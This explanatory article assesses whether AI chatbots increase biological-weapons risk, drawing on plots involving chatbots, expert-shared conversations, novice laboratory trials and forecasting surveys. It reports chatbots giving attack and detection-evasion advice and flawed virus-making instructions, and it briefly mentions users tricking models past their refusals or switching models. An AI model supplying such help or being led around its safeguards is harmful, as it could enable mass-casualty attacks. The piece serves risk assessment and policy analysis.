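Asking a chatbot about weapons does not show that a person can make one. People familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots, according to Mediafax's account of the *Wall Street Journal* investigation. As an invented example, suppose 500 people ask, one in 50 is serious, and one in 200 of the serious ones could finish the project with a good answer. The expected number of weapons is then 0.05. The Journal's investigation gives a rough idea of how many people ask, but nobody has measured what share are serious or what share of those could finish, and both affect the result just as much.

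Police and prosecutors have documented AI use in a few plots. In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician before any attack took place and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State. A lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already online.

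The other well-known cases involved explosives. Police in Las Vegas said in January 2025 that a soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a vehicle outside a hotel. That June, American prosecutors said that the man who bombed a California fertility clinic in May had also asked an AI chat program about explosives. In each case, only the attacker died. These cases show that some attackers now consult AI, but they might have carried out the attacks without it, since people built bombs from published instructions long before chatbots existed.

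### The users nobody sees

Developers can't see private use of open-weight models, so the known cases of misuse overrepresent careless people and people who needed a leading closed model enough to risk being noticed. As open models improve, fewer people will need to take that risk, so companies could report fewer cases even as misuse grows.

Some of the users Anthropic caught already had alternatives to Claude. A Chinese researcher building electronic warfare software also ran a private model on an internal network, and the Yemeni group had built simulation tools that work without Claude. The platform in the first biology case used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise describes people using different models at different stages of an operation. One company may therefore see only part of a project, and banning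 the account may do little to stop the rest.

### Alarmed experts and the companies' reply

In April 2026 biosecurity experts shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with The New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University whom an AI company had hired to test its model, said the model had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, including how to carry out an attack and avoid being caught. A chatbot gave a scientist in the Midwest 8,000 words of instructions for making a dangerous virus. The instructions contained errors, but he thought they could still have helped someone considerably.

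Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations weren't detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found the information in some of the conversations to be public and harmless, but also said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

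A chatbot may help people use information even if that information is already public. In the desk experiments, novices with models did much better than comparison groups that had the whole internet. The conversations can't show whether the chatbot helped, because nobody tried to follow the instructions and there was no comparison group. An expert reading a flawed plan can also fill in missing steps that a beginner couldn't, without noticing. When novices tried laboratory work in the Active Site trial, access to models made no significant difference.

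The newspaper showed the conversations to seven specialists. One of them, Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, said that experienced people find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one, and that chatbots could help skilled biologists refine their plans. If Kuhn is right, the most worrying chatbot answers are those that help with the later stages, and the trials with novices did not test those stages.

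### Whether knowledge or physical work is the main barrier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist, wrote in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. People with the discipline to become virologists usually have careers and no wish to kill, and people who want to kill on a large scale usually lack the skill. A model that could guide an ordinary person through the whole process of making a biological weapon would remove that protection.

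The reasoning is sound if the model can supply the ability. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubts that it can. He compares a virus to a Swiss watch and asks whether an amateur could take such a watch apart and reassemble it. But he worries about experienced people using AI, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about novices.

According to Lianhe Zaobao, Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University, told Australia's public broadcaster that AI is weakening the knowledge barrier, but that having a recipe is different from being able to carry it out. Experts in the same article put the cost of the necessary equipment and materials at tens of thousands of dollars. That would stop many individuals, but it is far less than the hundreds of millions that Aum Shinrikyo had. The experts also expect laboratory automation to keep reducing the need for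 manual skill.

Developers have found it hard to judge the risks of their own models. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer, then lowered the rating in the autumn.

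Some reports that appear to disagree could both be right because they assess different tools. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts two American reports, from the National Academies and RAND. The National Academies found that specialised biological design software could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen on its own, while RAND warned that language models were quickly approaching expert performance in biology.

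### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasters try to turn such opinions into probabilities. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they can draw on decades of recorded attacks in cybersecurity, but biology has no comparable database, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

The main study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting test described earlier.

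*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, notes that the median participant didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Tests showed that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a current risk of about 1.5% a year.

A second panel, surveyed by Parry and colleagues after o3's result, disagreed. Its median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though its definition also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The panels had different members, which may explain part of the difference. The first panel was also imagining AI that reached this level years earlier than expected, and its members may have assumed that such a model would be far more capable in other ways.

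A quarter of the second panel's members put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 members who answered again after learning the result of the Active Site trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved much closer together. The estimates include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so stopping every terrorist attack would not reduce the estimated risk to zero.

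If half the novices with models completed the core tasks in a future trial, instead of 5%, the panel's median forecast would be 1.3% instead of 0.3%. A tenfold increase in laboratory success would therefore raise the forecast risk only about fourfold, which suggests that the forecasters expect other barriers to stop many of the people who learn the techniques.

The first panel underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a written test, while the second overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Correcting only one of these mistakes would raise or lower the forecast, depending on which one was corrected.

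Events won't settle the matter soon. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would barely favour the lower estimate. But one epidemic that investigators traced to an attacker using AI would change most people's minds.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of a much larger panel of 272 AI experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, in this case over three rounds. Experts on the relevant risk gave a much higher estimate for a broader danger, a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. Their estimate was 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective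 precautions.

| Forecast | Event | Starting estimate | Changed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues, median of those who answered twice | Similar epidemic, or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.2% after the laboratory trial |
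| Righetti, model estimate | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% if AI helps many graduates |
| Saeri and colleagues, mean | Catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, over five years | 21% | 12% with precautions |

Spread evenly over five years, a 21% chance is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the epidemic forecasts. Most of that difference probably comes from the question's broad definition of a catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or severe damage to institutions. A very expensive cyberattack would count, and so would an army's use of autonomous weapons. The figure therefore doesn't show how likely the experts thought a biological attack was.

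It is also a mean, while the two epidemic surveys give medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 80%, the median is 1% but the mean is 8.9%. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

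In September 2026, a simpler survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found that 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main danger as lower barriers for less skilled groups and states (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The survey covered only the direction of change, so the 70% could include both someone who thinks the risk has risen from 0.3% to 0.4% and someone who thinks it has risen to 5%.

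Righetti calculates that the rise in the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The expected toll depends as much on this assumed size as on the chance of an epidemic.

### Forecasts with safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert estimated an annual risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live, dangerous virus. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline.

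Those safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of leading models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden answers. They would also require major economies to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes rules that governments have not adopted, and such rules would come too late for the open-weight models already in circulation.
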